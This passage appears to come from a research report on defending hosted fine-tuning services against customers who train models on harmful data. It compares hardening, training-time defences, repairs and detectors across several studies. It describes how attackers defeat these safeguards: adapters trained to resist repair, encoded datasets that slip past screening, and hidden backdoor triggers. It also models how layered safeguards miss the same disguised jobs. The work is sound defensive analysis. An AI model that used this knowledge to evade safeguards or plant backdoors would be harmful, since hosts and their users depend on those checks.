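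How well the repair works also depends on how the customer trained the model. Deleting two components restored nearly all refusals after a short job that changed only the attention layers, but only about a third of them after a longer job that changed more of the model. An attacker who trained an adapter to resist the repair defeated it completely. This attack requires control of the loss function, which customers have on a service like Tinker or when they upload their own adapters, but not in an ordinary hosted job.

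### Why hardened models wear down

A developer who cannot change customers' training runs can still harden the model beforehand, but *A Few Steps Further*, a study from May 2026, found that the protection usually fades as training continues. The researchers applied six hardening methods to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each hardened model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs.

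Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, increased from start to finish in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37. In most runs, it was already rising in the first epoch. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six hardened models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the model without hardening.

Protection held in one combination, a method called VAA applied to Zephyr-7B, where the score stayed below 0.07 throughout. However, the hardened model was much less capable to begin with, scoring 0.43 on a set of general tests, compared with 0.66 for the original.

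The researchers trace the erosion to the way developers build these defences. Many minimise a loss of the form

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

where L_align keeps the released model safe and useful, θ′ is the model after a short simulated attack, and R penalises θ′ for being harmful. If the simulation takes one training step and the attacker takes 3,375, the loss has nothing to say about most of the attacker's path. Other methods protect the model against small changes to its weights or activations, and longer training produces larger changes.

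The study assumes that the developer has released the weights, so nothing limits how long the attacker trains. A host can cap the number of epochs and could notice a file of 9,000 harmful records. But if it uses a hardened model with no other safeguard, it has the same limited protection.

By contrast, SAFEHOLD's average harmful response rate fell from 36.3 per cent after 300 updates to 23.1 per cent after 600, although the model was still training on harmful examples. This may be because SAFEHOLD applies its safety terms at every update. The runs were much shorter than those in the erosion study, so they don't show that SAFEHOLD would keep protecting the model indefinitely.

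### Tests that run several defences under one protocol

The SAFEHOLD experiments give the clearest measure of how much protection a host loses without control of training. They compared six defences on the same five models, using the same harmful data.

| Defence | What it does | Average harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.1% |
| Vaccine | Hardens the model before the job | 93.9% |
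| SafeMERGE | Blends selected layers with a safe adapter after the job | 82.8% |
| SBR | Keeps activations near the output close to the starting model's | 73.1% |
| BAR | Limits harmful learning during the job, then adds a module trained to refuse | 49.8% |
| Lisa | Alternates between the customer's data and safety examples | 47.4% |
| SAFEHOLD | Anchors refusals at every update | 23.1% |

SafeMERGE is the only black-box defence in the table, and its rate is 60 points higher than SAFEHOLD's. After harmless training, however, it left three of four models safer than they started. Repair alone therefore seems to give poor protection when a fine-tuning job consists entirely of harmful data.

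This gap probably overstates what a host would lose in practice. Files of 300 openly harmful records are the easiest for a safety classifier to catch, so a host that combined repair with data screening might never train on one. SAFEHOLD's developers also ran the comparison, which may favor their method because developers tend to know best how to tune their own.

The May 2026 lifecycle survey by Li and colleagues covers more black-box defences, but on smaller models (versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 with 1 to 4 billion parameters). Lisa and SaLoRA, the two training-time defences for refusals, did little against harmful data. With about 10 per cent harmful records, Lisa lowered the harmful response rate from 89.0 to 78.5 per cent on one safety-trained model and from 90.0 to 77.5 per cent on another. With 5 per cent harmful data, SaLoRA, which steers updates away from directions that affect safety,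 lowered the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from 96 to 84 per cent and from 94 to 88 per cent.

The customer's task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. These two models had an accuracy of between 53 and 55 per cent with or without Lisa, close to what guessing would give. Li and colleagues say that Lisa did not reduce accuracy on the task, but with accuracy this low, the experiment cannot show whether Lisa lets a customer's model learn.

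Training on harmless data did little damage for SaLoRA to prevent. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the same two models failed to refuse 5 and 1 per cent of harmful requests without SaLoRA, and both failed to refuse 1 per cent with it.

Li and colleagues also tested two repairs, Safe LoRA and Antidote, on models trained to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse when the trigger was present. The starting rates differ because the researchers trained separate models for each repair.

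| Model | Safe LoRA: before → after | Antidote: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% → 100% | 94% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% → 62% | 64% → 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety-trained | 80% → 70% | 84% → 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62% → 36% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, safety-trained | 8% → 0% | 4% → 6% |

Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so changes of a few points mean little. Antidote seriously harmed one of the models without safety training. Even with no trigger in the prompt, the share of requests the model did not refuse rose from 4 to 88 per cent. Results were better for safety-trained models, which hosted services normally start from, but neither repair reliably removed the trigger.

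BEAT, a text-only detector, did even worse. It looks for prompts that contain a trigger by checking whether they change the model's answer to a known harmful question. Its developers had reported near-perfect results on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the smaller models with the same kind of trigger, it caught at most 2 per cent of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

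Two other projects add less to this comparison. SafeTuneBed, a toolkit from 2025, lets researchers test hardening, training-time defences and repairs on the same datasets with the same measures. The TamperBench experiments included five hardened models but no data screening, repair or monitoring. None of the experiments described here compared a training-time defence with an auditing agent or a probe, although auditing agents and probes are among the more promising black-box safeguards.

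### Why published figures are hard to compare

Lisa appears in three of these sets of experiments, with very different results:

| Experiments | Models and data | No defence | Lisa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Antibody* | Llama-2-7B, four tasks, 20% harmful | 33.6% | 15.3% | 54% |
| *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* | Five models that can code, 100% harmful | 95.1% | 47.4% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, film reviews, about 10% harmful | 89.0% | 78.5% | 12% |

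Depending on the row, Lisa appears to halve the harm or barely reduce it. The share of harmful data doesn't explain the difference, since Lisa did worst in the experiment with the smallest share. The models, test prompts, training settings and judges also differ. In the *Antibody* experiments, a moderation model judged replies to general harmful requests. In the SAFEHOLD experiments, a language model scored replies to requests for malicious code from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful.

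The scoring method can decide whether a defence appears to work. The layer-freezing researchers scored 91,090 replies both by searching for refusal phrases and with the safety classifier Llama Guard. The methods disagreed on 9,653 replies. Llama Guard rated most of these safe even though they contained no refusal phrase. After harmful training, OLMo-2-13B gave almost no explicit refusals, whether or not its layers were frozen. But Llama Guard rated 89 to 95 per cent of its replies unsafe without freezing, and only 23 to 63 per cent with it. Some replies from models with frozen layers did not refuse but still gave an attacker nothing useful, because they repeated the request and then remarked that it was illegal.

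The results reported here all come from fairly small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to a closed model like GPT-4.1.

Few researchers tested their defence against attackers who knew about it. The layer-freezing team did, and models protected by freezing or by its two-component repair ended up refusing almost nothing. The erosion study deliberately varied only how long the attacker trained. The main tests of Antibody and SAFEHOLD used openly harmful records, and there is reason to doubt that either method would stop a disguised dataset. Antibody gives a record little weight only if the model is more likely to refuse the request than answer it, which may not be the case if the request is in a code the model has not yet learned. SAFEHOLD protects refusals of eight plain-language prompts, and a model can keep refusing those while it learns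 to answer encoded ones. Control of the training run may therefore add little protection against the customers who are hardest to stop.

### When several safeguards miss the same job

A host without control of training can combine several black-box safeguards. Suppose it screens the data, audits the finished model and monitors it in use, and each safeguard misses 40 per cent of malicious jobs. If their errors are independent, all three miss

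0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or 6.4 per cent of malicious jobs. Out of 1,000, 64 would get through.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because one well-disguised dataset can defeat all three safeguards. Let q be the share of malicious customers who use such a dataset, and let m be the share of the remaining jobs that each safeguard misses. Each safeguard still misses 40 per cent overall, so q + (1 − q)m = 0.4. If the errors on the remaining jobs are independent, the share that gets past all three is

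q + (1 − q)m³

| Share using a disguise that defeats all three (q) | Share each safeguard misses of the rest (m) | Share that gets past all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 33% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 25% | 21.3% |
| 30% | 14% | 30.2% |
| 40% | 0% | 40.0% |

Each safeguard on its own has the same detection rate in every row, so a host cannot find out which row it is in by testing the safeguards separately. Attackers also influence q, because more of them will use a disguise once it is known to work.

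Adding another safeguard with the same blind spot hardly helps. With q at 20 per cent, a fourth would reduce the share that gets through only from 21.3 to 20.3 per cent. A safeguard that also missed 40 per cent of jobs, but whose errors did not depend on the disguise, would reduce it to 8.5 per cent. Each added safeguard also creates more false alarms. If the host blocks a job whenever any of three safeguards flags it, and each wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest jobs independently, it blocks about 3 per cent of honest jobs.

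There is some evidence about how safeguards' errors overlap, but it comes from separate experiments. The clearest case for hosted fine-tuning is encoded data, which gets past content moderation, fixed safety tests and text classifiers. Against such data, a host using all three would have little more protection than a host using one. Adding an auditing agent that reads the data, or a probe trained on several encodings, would help more.

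Content filters and fixed tests sometimes miss different attacks. Li and colleagues tested an attack that uses only harmless records, which a content filter would pass. But it cut one model's refusals of plain harmful requests from 100 to 22 per cent, a drop that a fixed test would catch.

Several defences in the survey largely failed against the same attack, which targets the layer that turns words into numbers. The attack made text classifiers give the wrong label when a cue appeared. Three hardening methods left its success rate at 98 per cent or above on every model. Safe LoRA removed it completely in only one of six tests, Antidote had almost no effect on the Llama models, and BEAT again caught at most 2 per cent of the prompts with the cue. Because the attacker needs access to the weights, the risk applies to platforms that accept uploaded models, not to hosts that do the training themselves.

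A check on repaired adapters can also miss failed repairs. The layer-freezing researchers built a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the weight change, and set it to flag no more than 5 per cent of harmless adapters. Their two-component repair failed on 14 harmful adapters, and the detector flagged only three of them. A platform that used the detector to decide which repaired adapters were safe to serve would have released the other 11.

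Li and colleagues suggest that defences from different stages can add to each other, and give Vaccine and Lisa as an example, but they did not test the two together. To measure how much the safeguards overlap, a host would have to run all of them on the same malicious jobs, including disguised ones, and count the jobs that none of them catches.
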